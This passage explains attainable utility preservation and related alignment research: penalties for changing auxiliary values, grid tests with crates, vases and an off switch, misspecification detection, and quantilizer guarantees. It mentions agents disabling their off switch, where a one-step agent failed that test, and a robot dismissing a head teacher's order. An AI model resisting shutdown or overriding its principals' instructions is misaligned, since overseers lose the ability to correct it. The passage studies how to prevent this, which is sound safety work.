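*Attainable utility preservation* uses a set of goals that need not include the true one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the observation that designers can correct a wrong reward function later, but can't undo irreversible damage the agent has already done. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, for example, a better reward function will not repair it.

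The agent therefore pursues its main reward R but pays a penalty for changing what it could achieve under a set of auxiliary rewards. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most it could still collect under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in its present situation. It maximizes

R(a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(nothing).

Suppose that after doing nothing, the agent could collect 10, 8 and 6 under three auxiliary rewards. Pushing a crate into a corner would change these to 4, 8 and 3. The changes total 9 and the original values total 24, so with λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 9/24, or about 0.25. A detour around the crate that changes only one value, from 8 to 7, has a penalty of about 0.03.

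The absolute values have a similar effect to putting each goal and its negative on a maximin list, because any change counts against an action under both rules. But here the main reward can outweigh the penalty, so the agent doesn't have to stay idle. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off can achieve more under many auxiliary rewards, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

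In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids, each with a possible side effect that the main reward did not include. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back in danger, or block a pallet that was on its way to someone. The auxiliary rewards were random numbers assigned to the grid's possible states. The agents could usually complete the task without the side effect, and as few as five random rewards were enough.

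The simplest version of the agent, which looked only one step ahead, failed the off-switch test because disabling the switch changed the first step's auxiliary value by only 1. The full effect, counting later steps, was 250. A version that used a model to look further ahead could account for such delayed effects. An agent with λ above 1 never finished the task. Reaching the target was worth 1, but it also ended the game and reduced all the auxiliary values to zero, which made the penalty equal to λ.

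*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then found that a single random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects in a larger simulated world. These early experiments support the assumption that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others, which replaces the assumption that the true goal is in the set. For example, breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the true one.

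The random rewards depended on the complete state of the grid, so they covered every feature of it. The designers did not have to label the crate as valuable, but the agent's description of the world had to include it.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) identifies three limitations of the original method: it requires calculating the best achievable value for every auxiliary reward, offers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and gives no formal guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm. Even when the method works, it mainly preserves the chance to correct the agent, and somebody still has to notice the mistake and supply a better goal.

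### Noticing that nothing fits

A test of fit can sometimes detect from the data that the true goal is missing from the set. For example, the 100 heads that misled the coin learner were almost three standard deviations below the number her favoured hypothesis predicted.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies this idea to robots that learn what a person wants. The robot estimates how well any of its hypotheses can explain the person's behaviour, and uses that estimate to decide how to learn from it. The paper demonstrates the method on a robot arm that people taught by showing it how to do a task or by pushing it while it moved.

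Such a check would help the robot that dismissed the head teacher's order because its model left out health. If the robot noticed that its model explained the order poorly, it could ask her about the order, although it could not identify health as the missing feature from the poor fit alone.

No test of this kind can reveal an error that appears only in new situations. If a goal V agrees with U\* in every situation so far and differs only elsewhere, the data are exactly as probable under V as under U\*. A test that wrongly rejects V 5 percent of the time when V is true therefore also rejects V only 5 percent of the time when U\* is true. In the mouse's case, if the cheese has been in the corner of every maze, no analysis of those mazes can show which of the two goals the designers intended.

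Past checks can still support a guarantee if they put an upper limit on how common hidden errors are in trusted behaviour. Suppose the head teacher examines 300 randomly chosen ordinary timetables and finds no hidden harm. She can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of ordinary timetables are harmful. This gives little assurance about an optimizer that searches every possible timetable. For a quantilizer that draws from the same distribution as the checks, it limits the chance of picking a harmful timetable to 2 percent if q = 0.5, but if q = 0.01 the limit is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. To bring the limit below 1 percent at q = 0.01, she would need about 30,000 checks that find no harm, and each check would have to be able to recognize the harm.
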